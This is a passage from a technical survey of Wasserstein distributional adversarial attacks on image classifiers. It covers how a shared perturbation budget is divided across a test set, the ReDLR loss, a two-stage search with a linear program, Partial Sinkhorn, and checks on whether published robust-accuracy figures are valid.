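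$$0.0596\times 4+0.0781\times 16+0.1807\times 64\approx 13.1,$$

or about a fifth of the budget. The attacker spends the remaining four fifths on images beyond 8/255, about which these tests give no information. One more test at 16/255 could help a great deal. If it left no more than 33.2% of the images correct, the remaining budget would be enough to bring order-2 accuracy down to 33.2% as well. That is a lower figure than the 40.05% that Bai and colleagues obtained with their distributional attack.

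How far the curve should extend depends on the order and on the accuracy drop δ that the per-example attack causes at ε. If distances to error are spread evenly, the distributional attacker reaches images up to a radius of

$$r=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{p+1}{\delta}\Big)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

The TRADES network loses 31.8 points at 8/255, which gives a radius of about 17/255 at order 2 and 20/255 at order 1. It is therefore reasonable to measure clean accuracy and accuracy at radii of ε/4, ε/2, ε, 1.5ε, 2ε and 3ε. More radii are useful if accuracy is still high at the largest radius or falls steeply between two of them.

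The evaluator should pool the results of the six tests. A perturbation that causes an error at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an image that fails at one radius counts as failing at all larger ones. This keeps the accuracy curve from rising when a search at a larger radius misses an error already found at a smaller one. Minimum-distance attacks fill in the curve between the chosen radii, since each one returns a distance at which an image fails.

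AutoAttack may take too long to run at every radius. Bai and colleagues timed it at 175 seconds for 100 images on a ResNet-18 and 2,369 seconds on a WideResNet-70-16, their largest type of network. For the full CIFAR-10 test set, that is about 5 hours and 66 hours per radius. They used PGD at the smaller radii for this reason. A workable plan is to run AutoAttack at ε and 2ε and a faster attack, such as the minimum-margin attack, at the other radii. Using a random sample of 1,000 test images also saves time, but gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The report should name the attack used for each point, because a bend in the curve may come from a change of attack rather than from the model.

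## Running gradient attacks that share one budget across the test set

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can move every image up to its own limit. When the whole test set shares one budget, the attacker also has to decide how far to move each image. The fixed penalty that Sinha and colleagues apply to each change determines these distances, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the radius in advance. In 2023, Bai and colleagues published a gradient attack that works for a chosen radius. It needs little more than the gradients that PGD already computes, so it is a natural first distributional attack to run. However, it can leave accuracy well above the true minimum, and per-example results alone can sometimes show this.

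### How far each image moves

Let V(ε) be the worst average loss over the order-p Wasserstein ball of radius ε around a test set of n images, so that V(0) is the ordinary average loss. For any order above 1, and any loss whose rate of change has an upper limit, Bai and colleagues show that

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

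Here $g_i$ is the size of the loss gradient at image i, measured as the steepest rise in loss per unit of change in the ground norm. For the largest-pixel-change norm, $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every pixel value can move by the full amount at once. For the Euclidean norm, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. The sensitivity Υ is the initial rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the budget grows from zero, and $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that shrinks faster than ε.

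The formula comes from a small allocation problem. Moving image i a short distance $m_i$ in the best direction raises its loss by about $g_i m_i$. The attacker therefore maximises the average of $g_i m_i$ while keeping the average of $m_i^p$ at or below $\varepsilon^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is εΥ, and the distances that reach it are

$$m_i=\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

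At order 2, q is also 2, so each image moves in proportion to its gradient. For two images with gradient sizes 1 and 3, the sensitivity is $\sqrt{(1+9)/2}=\sqrt5\approx 2.24$, so the images move by 0.45ε and 1.34ε. With a budget of 8/255, these distances are 3.6/255 and 10.7/255. The squares of 0.45 and 1.34 are 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1, so the attack uses the whole budget. The average loss rises by about 2.24ε, compared with 2ε if both images had moved by ε.

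At order infinity, q is 1, so the exponent q − 1 is zero and every image moves by ε regardless of the size of its gradient. In the largest-pixel-change norm, the best direction is the sign of the gradient, which gives the fast gradient sign method. Repeating it in shorter steps, with each image clipped to its own limit, gives PGD.

Lower orders concentrate the budget on fewer images. At order 1.5, q is 3, so the image with gradient 3 moves nine times as far as the one with gradient 1. At order 1, the linear approximation would put the entire budget on the image with the largest gradient. In a test set of 10,000, that image would have to move by 10,000ε, far outside the range of pixel values. Bai and colleagues exclude order 1 from the theorem, so an order-1 evaluation needs another way of dividing the budget.

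### The steps and the shared limit

The full attack repeats the update

$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_i^t+\alpha\,h_i\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}\Big).$$

The direction $h_i$ is the sign of the gradient under the largest-pixel-change norm, or the gradient divided by its length under the Euclidean norm. In each round, the attack has to compute the gradients for all test images before moving any of them, because Υ depends on the whole set. Bai and colleagues used 50 rounds, and their attacks took 1 to 12 hours on a single GPU.

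The projection Π cannot clip each image separately, because no image has a limit of its own. Appendix C of the paper multiplies all the perturbations by one common factor instead:

$$x_i'\;\leftarrow\;x_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{D}\,(x_i'-x_i),\qquad D=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

It then clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. Suppose two images have moved by 6/255 and 12/255 at order 2. Then D is 9.5/255, so meeting a budget of 8/255 requires scaling both perturbations by 0.84, which reduces the distances to 5.1/255 and 10.1/255.

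In principle, D should be the Wasserstein distance, which requires an optimal transport solver to match the original images with the perturbed ones. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they paired each image with its own perturbed copy. This pairing never underestimates the distance, so the attack stays within its budget. Any overestimate is probably small, since two different photographs nearly always differ by much more than 8/255 in at least one pixel.

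The formula also enlarges the perturbations when D is less than ε. Rescaling only when D exceeds ε is equally valid, but evaluators who do this should check D after the last round, because a value well below ε means the attack left part of its budget unused.

Rescaling can also undo errors. If the model misclassifies the first image in the example only when the change is at least 5.5/255, it gets the image wrong at 6/255 and right again when rescaling shrinks the change to 5.1/255. Accuracy can therefore go up between rounds. The perturbed test set satisfies the budget after every round, so the evaluator can record the accuracy each time and report the lowest value.

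Per-example tests can count an image as broken if any run breaks it, but this rule is not valid when the images share a budget. One run may use the whole budget to break half of the test set, and another may use it to break the other half, but the budget may not be enough to break both. Combining perturbations from different runs therefore requires recalculating how much of the budget they use in total.

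### Losses that waste the budget

Perturbing images that the model already misclassifies wastes budget, and attacks that maximize cross-entropy use a large part of the budget on them. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the correct label, so it is 0.1 for an image whose correct label has probability 0.9, and 0.9 when that probability is 0.1. If the scores of both images respond equally strongly to pixel changes, an order-2 attack moves the misclassified image nine times as far and uses 81 times as much of the budget on it.

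The DLR loss has a different problem because it has no upper limit on misclassified images, while on correctly classified images it lies between −1 and 0. Suppose three wrong classes have scores of 5, 4.9 and 3, and the correct class has a score of 1. The loss is (5 − 1)/(5 − 3) = 2. If the attacker raises the third score from 3 to 4.8, the loss becomes (5 − 1)/(5 − 4.8) = 20. This gains 18 on an image that was already misclassified, whereas bringing a correctly classified image to the decision boundary gains at most 1. The gradient also grows as the denominator shrinks, so the attack may give the same image a larger share of the budget in the next round.

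Bai and colleagues therefore proposed the rectified DLR loss, or ReDLR:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y)=\min\{\mathrm{DLR}(z,y),\,0\}.$$

This loss equals DLR for correctly classified images and 0 for misclassified ones. A misclassified image therefore has zero gradient and does not move. It also adds nothing to Υ, so the other images take longer steps.

In the two-image example, suppose the model already misclassifies the image with gradient 3. With DLR and a budget of 8/255, the other image moves by only 3.6/255. With ReDLR, the gradients are 0 and 1, so Υ is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$ and the other image can move by 11.3/255. If its distance to error is 5/255, the ReDLR attack has enough budget to cause an error but the DLR attack does not. A per-example attack at 8/255 would also have enough budget.

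The same saving occurs during the attack. Images near the decision boundary are misclassified early and stop moving, which leaves later steps for images farther away. ReDLR is unsuitable for updating a network's weights because its flat region would prevent the network from learning from misclassified images. In their 2025 paper on distributional training, Bai and colleagues use ReDLR only to perturb the images, and they train the network with cross-entropy.

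ReDLR still uses some of the budget on images that never become errors. It moves every correctly classified image in proportion to its gradient, whereas the best allocation leaves images beyond a cut-off distance unchanged. At order 2, the wasted share of the budget is the sum of squared distances moved by images that are still correctly classified at the end, divided by the same sum over all images.

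### Results on RobustBench and a consistency check

Bai and colleagues compared the three losses on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Ground norm and budget | AutoAttack, per-example | Cross-entropy, order 2 | DLR, order 2 | ReDLR, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

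Every per-example attack also satisfies the order-2 budget, so a distributional attack has failed if it leaves accuracy higher than a per-example attack with the same radius and ground norm does. In the largest-pixel-change norm, the distributional attack leaves accuracy 3.7 points higher when it uses the cross-entropy loss and 21.3 points higher when it uses the DLR loss. In the Euclidean norm, the attack with the DLR loss leaves accuracy 2.9 points higher.

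After a failed check, the evaluator can use the per-example accuracy as an upper bound on order-2 accuracy until the attack is fixed. An easy fix to try is starting the distributional attack from the per-example attack's images. The evaluator should check each network separately, since an average can hide individual failures.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that the attack is good. In the Euclidean norm, cross-entropy passes by 1.2 points, but ReDLR lowers accuracy by 12.9 points more than cross-entropy does.

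#### A stricter check from a larger radius

Per-example results at twice the radius give a much stricter test. At order 2, a budget of 4/255 is enough to move a quarter of the test set by 8/255, because a quarter of 8² is 4². So if a per-example attack at 8/255 lowers accuracy by at least 25 points, order-2 accuracy at 4/255 must be at least 25 points below clean accuracy.

AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 84.59% to 55.54% at 8/255, so the model's order-2 accuracy at 4/255 is at most 59.59%. The ReDLR attack lowered it only to 64.73%, which is at least five points too high. The simpler check against per-example accuracy at 4/255 did not reveal this gap, because 64.73% is well below the per-example figure of 72.74%.

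Some of the images fail at shorter distances, which makes the bound tighter still. Bai and colleagues report a per-example accuracy of 79.25% at 2/255 for this network. In units of (1/255)², breaking every image that fails by 8/255 uses at most

$$0.0534\times4+0.0651\times16+0.1720\times64\approx12.3$$

of the 16 available at order 2. The order-2 accuracy at 4/255 is therefore no higher than 55.54%, over nine points below the result of the ReDLR attack.

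The attack does better on some networks. The 2020 network's accuracy falls from 51.56% under per-example attack to 29.66% at order 2 with a budget of 8/255. For this network, the same calculation gives a bound of 51.56% at 4/255, and the ReDLR attack reached 51.23%. Checking the order-2 results at 8/255 in this way requires per-example tests at 16/255.

#### A test with a known answer

Bai and colleagues also tested their attack on a case where they knew the true accuracy under attack. They took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-distance method, to find a small change to each image that caused an error. The root mean square of these changes was 0.000711, or less than a fifth of one brightness step. An order-2 attacker with this budget can cause an error on all 1,000 images by using those changes, so the true accuracy is 0%. The 50-step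 ReDLR attack reduced accuracy to 6.6%.

The Carlini–Wagner attack took about 4.5 hours and the ReDLR attack about 50 minutes, although on different GPUs. The budget was 22 times smaller than the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so the result may be too favourable to the ReDLR attack. An evaluator can repeat the test on the network under study with any minimum-distance attack. If the network still classifies 20% of the images correctly under the ReDLR attack when the true figure is 0%, the attack's other accuracy figures for that network are probably also much too high.

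The published accuracies seem reproducible. On the ResNet-18 at 8/255, Bai and colleagues report an order-2 accuracy of 46.58%, and Le and colleagues obtained 46.71% with the same method. A different search and budget allocation then lowered the accuracy to 25.19%.

### When the budget is too large for the expansion

The expansion approximates the worst-case loss only for small budgets. The ReDLR loss, for example, can never exceed 0, whereas V(0) + εΥ grows without bound as ε increases. If the average ReDLR loss is −0.6 and Υ is 15, the approximation reaches 0 at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255, and gives impossible positive losses for larger budgets.

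Bai and colleagues found that the worst-case ReDLR loss at order 2 bends below the line, while per-example cross-entropy rises faster than the line. They consider 8/255 to be outside the linear range for most networks in the per-example case. When they tested fast accuracy bounds based on the expansion at order 2, they used budgets of only 1/510 and 1/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

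A single large step is therefore a poor attack at 8/255. It divides the budget according to the gradients at the original images, so an image with a steep gradient may move far past its nearest error. Shorter steps reduce this problem because the attack recalculates the gradients and Υ after each one.

Two networks appear in both papers by Bai and colleagues, and their results give a rough idea of how much the number of steps matters. With 50 steps in 2023, order-2 accuracy at 8/255 was 40.05% for the TRADES network and 48.51% for the network that Gowal and colleagues trained with extra data. With 20 steps in 2025, it was 42.99% and 50.99%. Other settings may have differed too, but differences of 2.9 and 2.5 points are a good reason to repeat the step-doubling test for the distributional attack.

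Running more steps does not solve the allocation problem, because each step makes the changes that raise the average loss fastest at that point, and these may not lead to the most errors at the end.

### Dividing the test set into batches

GPUs usually process a test set in batches, but running the whole attack separately on each batch makes it weaker, because the attacker can't move budget from one batch to another. If every batch has a budget of ε, the combined attack still satisfies the overall limit, so its accuracy is a valid upper bound. With one image per batch, this becomes a per-example attack with a limit of ε on each image. For two images with gradients of 1 and 3, the average loss then rises by 2ε, compared with 2.24ε under a shared budget.

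Equal budgets weaken the attack much less when batches are large and random, because their sensitivities are similar. If sensitivity varies by about 10% from batch to batch, equal budgets reduce the first-order rise in loss at order 2 by only about 0.5%. The reduction could be larger for batches sorted by class, since some classes are easier to attack than others.

An evaluator can avoid the loss because the network's weights do not change during a test. The code can compute gradients batch by batch, store them, add up the terms of Υ and only then move all the images. It can calculate D in the same way. In single precision, the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 123 MB, and 5,000 ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels take about 3 GB. The gradients need the same amount again, and an ordinary server can hold both.

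#### Batch budgets based on sensitivity

During training, the weights change after every batch, so recalculating Υ over the whole training set each time would be very slow. In 2025, Bai and colleagues proposed giving each batch B a budget in proportion to its own sensitivity $\Upsilon_B$:

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

The attack then runs for 20 steps within each batch. At order 2, with batches of equal size, $\Upsilon^2$ is the average of $\Upsilon_B^2$, so the squared budgets average exactly $\varepsilon^2$. If the images with gradients 1 and 3 are each their own batch, their budgets are 0.45ε and 1.34ε, the same distances as in the attack on the whole set.

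To save time, Bai and colleagues estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training set. An evaluator should instead calculate Υ from all the test images. If the estimate is 5% too low, every batch budget is about 5% too high, and the resulting accuracy is no longer a valid upper bound at ε.

Bai and colleagues compared the batch method with a per-example attack and the full order-2 attack on five networks.

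| Network | Per-example | Order 2, batch budgets | Order 2, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (TRADES) | 70.61% | 63.99% | 57.56% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 76.27% | 68.61% | 61.32% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 80.58% | 70.16% | 67.02% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 90.49% | 76.57% | 76.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 90.64% | 78.19% | 77.21% |

The batch method passes the simple consistency check on all five networks, with accuracies 6.6 to 13.9 points below the per-example ones. Bai and colleagues describe it as slightly less effective than the full attack. That description fits the last two networks, where the gap between the two attacks is at most one point, but the gap is 6.4 and 7.3 points on the first two. This is possibly because the method fixes each batch's budget at the start, so when many images in one batch are misclassified early, it cannot transfer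 the unused budget to another batch.

These figures probably come from training images, which the networks had already seen and on which the paper also estimates Υ. They are not test accuracies. The table's caption does not specify a data split, but the same paper gives test accuracies for the TRADES network of 57.05% under the per-example attack and 42.99% at order 2, which are 13.6 and 14.6 points lower. For the network by Wang and colleagues, the differences are 20.0 and 25.1 points. Comparisons within a row are still useful if all three attacks used the same images, although the gaps may differ on test images. Comparisons with test results are not valid, and reading the 63.99% as a test result would overstate the TRADES network's order-2 accuracy by at least 21 points.

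## Optimising which examples are moved and how much of their weight

The Wasserstein gradient attack uses the same gradients to set both the direction and the distance each image moves, so part of the shared budget goes to images that never become errors. The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) by Le and colleagues sets the two separately. It first searches for errors near each image, regardless of how much of the budget they would use, and then calculates which of them fit within it.

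WDA refers to different attacks in the October 2025 and October 2026 versions of the paper, so their figures are not comparable. In the first version, from 2025, WDA could place the altered data on up to 2N points for a test set of N images. The 2026 version uses the two-stage method.

### Finding candidate points

The first stage treats each correctly classified image on its own. It selects the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet. For each of these rivals it starts at the original image and, in the largest-pixel-change norm, repeats the step

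$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\big(f_j(x^t)-f_y(x^t)\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the rival's score and $f_y$ the correct class's score. The path ends at the first image that the model misclassifies, whatever the wrong answer is, or after 16 steps.

The last correct image on the path and the first misclassified one are at most ε/4 apart. Eight rounds of bisection shrink that gap to 1/256 of its length, which for CIFAR images is less than a hundredth of a brightness step. The search keeps the closest misclassified image found on any path.

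Suppose the image shows a cat, the rivals are dog, frog and truck, and ε is 8/255. The path towards "dog" reaches an error on its fourth step, between 6/255 and 8/255 from the original, and bisection places it at 6.7/255. The path towards "frog" reaches an error at 8.9/255, and the path towards "truck" reaches none. The candidate point is the one at 6.7/255.

No path depends on any other image, so an evaluator can run this stage in batches of any size without weakening the attack. The stage takes at most 48 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10 and 160 on ImageNet.

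Le and colleagues also add candidates from other attacks, including both the points these attacks return and the closer errors that bisection finds starting from those points.

### Dividing the weight

Each image i now has a set $C_i$ of candidates, which always includes the original image at distance zero. Write $d_{ic}$ for the distance of candidate c from the original, and let $e_{ic}$ be 1 if the model misclassifies the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The second stage chooses how much of the image's weight $\mu_i$ to put on each candidate by solving a linear program:

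$$\max_{w\ge 0}\;\sum_i\sum_{c\in C_i}w_{ic}\,e_{ic}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in C_i}w_{ic}=\mu_i\;\text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i\sum_{c\in C_i}w_{ic}\,d_{ic}^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

When the attacker maximises the number of errors, only the nearest misclassified candidate of each image matters, and the program reduces to the knapsack problem. Other losses need the general program. With cross-entropy, an image may have one candidate with a loss of 0.8 at a distance of 6/255 and another with a loss of 3 at 12/255, and solving the program determines whether the higher loss justifies the longer move.

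The resulting distribution needs at most N + 1 points. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where there are no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that weights be non-negative. Here there are N + 1 constraints, one on each image's weight and one on the budget. Each image needs at least one positive variable to hold its weight, so at most one image can have two. The attacker therefore splits at most one image's weight between two points, and the attack's strength comes from the choice of which images to move.

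At order infinity, the program rules out every candidate farther than ε from its original, so it does no more than a per-example attack. Le and colleagues compared the two ways of using the same attack at this order, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.06 points.

### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues tested ten networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet, all using the norm that measures the largest change to any pixel. They gave the fullest comparison for one ResNet-18 per data set.

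| Accuracy of the ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Per-example, AutoAttack | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| Order 2, gradient attack used directly | 46.71% | 14.52% | 15.26% |
| Order 2, gradient attack refined and reweighted | 31.42% | 8.14% | 8.29% |
| Order 2, new search | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |
| Order 1, new search | 12.89% | 2.03% | 1.30% |

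"Used directly" means that each image's whole weight goes to the point the Wasserstein gradient attack returned. For the refined version, Le and colleagues also ran that attack with a budget of 4ε, bisected its errors and used the linear program to choose among all the points. The final distribution still had to stay within the budget of ε.

At order 1, the new search was weaker than the gradient attack's candidates on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Those candidates reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so the order-1 robust accuracy of both networks on these images is 0%. The new search left accuracy at 2.03% and 1.30%, probably because it found no error for some images in 16 steps, and such images count as correct at any budget.

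Pooling the candidates from several searches would avoid this, but Le and colleagues kept the searches separate in order to compare them.

Their averages over all the networks for each data set show how much the source of candidates matters at order 2. Mean running times on one H100 GPU are in brackets.

| Source of candidates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 29.52% (21 min) | 9.08% (22 min) | 17.71% (48 min) |
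| Wasserstein gradient attack | 33.63% (49 min) | 14.21% (44 min) | 25.06% (73 min) |
| Minimum-margin attack | 36.91% (25 min) | 13.53% (19 min) | 24.49% (19 min) |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 40.41% (56 min) | 20.63% (45 min) | 28.26% (35 min) |
| APGD with DLR | 43.40% (57 min) | 23.11% (45 min) | 30.71% (36 min) |

The new search gave the lowest order-2 accuracy on 17 of the 18 networks. On the remaining one, an undefended CIFAR-10 network, every attack reduced accuracy to 0%. That network lowers the CIFAR-10 averages; without it, the new search's mean is 32.80%. At order 1, the new search had the lowest mean on CIFAR-10 (17.97%) and ImageNet (8.84%), but on CIFAR-100 the minimum-margin attack's mean was slightly lower (2.43% against 2.80%).

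Used directly, the gradient attack left mean order-2 accuracies of 45.56%, 23.24% and 35.10% on the three data sets. These are all higher than those left by APGD with DLR, the weakest source of candidates in the table. So after bisection had shortened its moves and the linear program had chosen among them, an ordinary per-example attack lowered accuracy more, on average, than an attack designed for the shared budget.

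Even for the strongest CIFAR-10 defence, the largest network by Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy falls from 73.82% under the per-example attack to 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1. The new search took 73 minutes on this network, and the gradient attack took 197 minutes.

### What accounts for the drop

The ResNet-18's accuracy is lower under the order-2 limit (25.19%) than under the per-example limit (55.54%) because the order-2 limit gives the attacker more freedom. Under the per-example limit, the new search is the weaker of the two attacks, leaving accuracy at 58.54%. The fall from 46.71% to 25.19% is entirely due to a better attack, since both figures are for the same order-2 limit.

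One can estimate each effect by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three ResNet-18 networks.

| What changes | What stays the same | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: per-example to order 2 | The new search's candidates | 33.35 | 25.85 | 24.15 |
| Gradient attack: direct to refined and reweighted | Order-2 budget | 15.29 | 6.38 | 6.97 |
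| Candidates: gradient attack's to new search's | Order-2 budget, linear program | 6.23 | 4.05 | 5.64 |

These effects overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. Accuracy also falls less on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, partly because those networks had less left to lose.

The wider threat has the largest effect in all three columns, but the measured size of the effect depends on the candidates. With AutoAttack's points on CIFAR-10, the same change of budget lowers accuracy from 55.54% to 34.96%, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. When an attack pushes examples farther than necessary, moving them uses more of the budget, so the measured drop understates the damage that a shared budget allows.

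The effect of refining and reweighting the gradient attack is harder to separate into parts, because it combines bisection, better allocation and the extra candidates from the larger budget. Together these can have an effect even if none of them has one alone. For example, with four equally weighted images at order 2 and a budget of 8/255, the squared distances may total at most 4 × 64 = 256, where distances are in units of 1/255.

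| Image | Move in the direct attack | Error after this move? | Nearest error found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Yes | 5 |
| B | 10 | Yes | 9 |
| C | 8 | No | 12 |
| D | 7 | No | 11 |

The direct attack uses 249 of the 256 units and leaves an accuracy of 50%. Bisection shortens the moves of A and B to 5 and 9, but the direct attack already had both images misclassified, so accuracy stays at 50%. Reweighting the direct attack's points frees the 113 units used on C and D, but there are no other misclassified points to use them on. Accuracy falls only when the attacker also has misclassified points for C and D. Moving A, B and D to their nearest misclassified points then uses 25 + 81 + 121 = 227 units, and the remaining 29 are enough to move a fifth of C's weight, which lowers accuracy to 20%.

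In an ablation, Le and colleagues ran the linear program on the candidates of the four comparison attacks with and without bisected points. Bisection lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2, depending on the attack and the data set. At order infinity, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points for the gradient attack and by at most 0.03 points for the others. The gradient attack gained more because bisection brought some of its errors from beyond ε to within ε.

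A rough calculation shows why bisection helps per-example attacks so much. APGD usually pushes at least one pixel to the limit, so its errors lie at a distance of about ε or 4ε even when the model already fails at a much smaller distance. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, APGD with cross-entropy breaks 26.2% of the images at 8/255, which uses 26.2% of the budget at order 2. The remaining budget can cover only errors at 4ε, each of which uses 16 times as much, so the attack breaks another 0.738/16 = 4.6% of the images. Accuracy would therefore be about 54% without bisection, compared with the 36.42% that Le and colleagues obtained with it.

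An evaluator who wants to know which kind of candidate point matters for a particular network can save all the candidates and solve the program with the direct points only, then with the points from larger budgets, and finally with the bisected points. Sorting 10,000 distances takes a fraction of a second, so the repeated solves add almost nothing to the running time of the attacks.

### How fair the comparison between searches is

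The comparison attacks supplied candidates at only two budgets, ε and 4ε, while the new search checks for an error after every step of ε/4. This probably put the comparison attacks at a disadvantage in the range that matters most. If the ResNet-18's distances to error are spread evenly, an order-2 attacker with a budget of 8/255 reaches images up to about 17/255 from an error. The comparison attacks ran at 8/255 and 32/255, so they could find an error at 12/255 only by bisecting a line towards a point chosen at the larger budget. That line may cross the boundary well beyond the nearest error.

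A better test would also run the minimum-margin attack at 1.5ε, 2ε and 3ε. The lead it would have to overcome is modest, since at order 2 the new search's mean accuracy was about four points below that of the best competing source on the two CIFAR data sets and about seven points below on ImageNet. There would be time for extra budgets on ImageNet, where the minimum-margin attack took 19 minutes on average and the new search took 48.

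Minimum-distance attacks are a more serious omission. Le and colleagues list DDN, FMN, FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack among the methods that can supply candidates, but report no separate figures for any of them, even in the appendix. Like the new search, these attacks look for the nearest error, and FMN would be the natural competitor in the largest-pixel-change norm. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence supports the new search over attacks with a fixed budget, but gives little indication of how it compares with other searches for the nearest error.

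Le and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only the three ResNet-18 networks, to limit the computation. It took about 5 to 25 times as long as the new search. It was the strongest attack at order infinity, but at order 2 it was weaker than the minimum-margin attack on all three networks, probably because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. FAB, the attack in the ensemble that searches for nearby errors, therefore never runs on most of the images that APGD has already broken. The ranking might differ on larger networks, but AutoAttack's slowness would still make it an unattractive source of candidates.

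The new search can also have trouble. On the 2023 network by Xu and colleagues, where it did badly under the per-example limit, it beat the gradient attack's refined points by only 0.8 points at order 2, compared with 3.8 to 8.5 points on the other eight defended CIFAR-10 networks. Pooling candidates is most likely to help in cases like this.

The published pseudocode has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so implementations need checking before anyone relies on the method's figures. If an implementation follows the pseudocode literally, some candidates are not valid images, and the distances may be shorter than any real attacker could achieve. The evaluator should clip the image after every step and measure the distance afterwards.

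Bisection also leaves each candidate only just inside the error region. Saving it as a standard image file rounds every pixel value to a whole brightness step, which may cause the model to classify it correctly again. If the attacker has to submit such files, the evaluator should round each candidate, rerun the model on it and use the rounded image's distance in the linear program.

### Partial Sinkhorn

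Bertolace and colleagues instead address the waste of budget on misclassified images by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective. Their attack works at order 1 and makes one altered copy of each image. The ground norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same norm as a small change to many.

They scale each image x so that its pixel values add up to 1, and describe the change to it by a plan P, where $P_{ijk}$ is the brightness that moves from pixel j to pixel k in image i. Moving a unit of brightness between two different pixels costs 2, however far apart they are. Moving 5% of the brightness from one pixel to another thus costs 0.10, which equals the sum of the two pixel changes. With v for the altered images, the attack solves

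$$\min_{v,P}\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{-\ell(v_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{j,k}P_{ijk}\log P_{ijk}\Big\}$$

subject to an average cost of at most ε, with the brightness that leaves each pixel adding up to x and the brightness that arrives adding up to v. The first term rewards a high loss. The second is an entropy penalty, which discourages plans that concentrate the movement, and λ sets its strength.

The algorithm's outer loop replaces the loss with its tangent at the current altered images. The inner loop rescales the plan so that the brightness leaving each pixel matches the source image, and adjusts a penalty on movement until the total movement fits the budget. The standard Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the plan to match both a known source and a known target. Here the target is the altered image, which is not known in advance, so the algorithm matches only the source and is called "partial".

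On 1,000 synthetic points in two dimensions, the attack without the penalty pushed misclassified points to extreme positions. With the penalty, points near the decision boundary moved just far enough to cross it. But the penalty can also use up budget on changes that cause no errors, because without the loss term it would spread each image's brightness towards a uniform grey. Bertolace and colleagues acknowledge that it can pull the solution away from the best attack, an effect that vanishes as λ approaches zero.

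The convergence result guarantees only that any convergent subsequence of the algorithm's iterates converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best attack. It also assumes that the loss is convex in the input, which is true for a linear classifier with logistic loss but generally not for deep networks.

Bertolace and colleagues tested Partial Sinkhorn on linear classifiers for two pairs of MNIST digits, 0 against 1 and 3 against 8. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at equal average absolute change and reported the accuracies as curves. Partial Sinkhorn lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, most clearly when the change was small. It needed on average 7 outer and 56 inner iterations. An inner loop took about 394 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images on a single processor core.

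For a linear two-class model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so FGSM's single step is already the best per-example attack in the largest-pixel-change norm, apart from clipping. The comparison's main weakness is that it measures change in a different norm, for which FGSM was not designed. In the earlier linear example, with a score of 1.2 and a distance to error of 0.03, FGSM has to change every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.03, a total change of 23.5. If six pixels have weights of about 0.2 and enough room to change by 1, changing only those six can cause the same error with a total change of about 6.

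FGSM also gives every image the same budget, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage comes from sharing the budget and how much from choosing better pixels. For a linear model, a much stricter test would be to calculate each image's distance to error by changing the most influential pixels first, and then solve the knapsack problem for the exact worst-case accuracy. The gap between that accuracy and Partial Sinkhorn's result would show how good the attack is.

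For evaluating a deep network, Partial Sinkhorn is currently best seen as one more possible source of candidates for the linear program. A direct implementation would also need far more memory there, because each plan has an entry for every pair of pixel values, about 0.6 million for an MNIST image and 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

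## Checking attack results against proven bounds

Attacks have shown that the order-2 robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255 is at most 25.19%, but the true figure could be as low as 0%. Proving a higher lower bound requires a certificate. Some certificates bound the worst-case loss, and others bound the worst-case accuracy directly. Some quick formulas look like certificates but prove nothing at the usual budgets.

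### The bound behind penalised training

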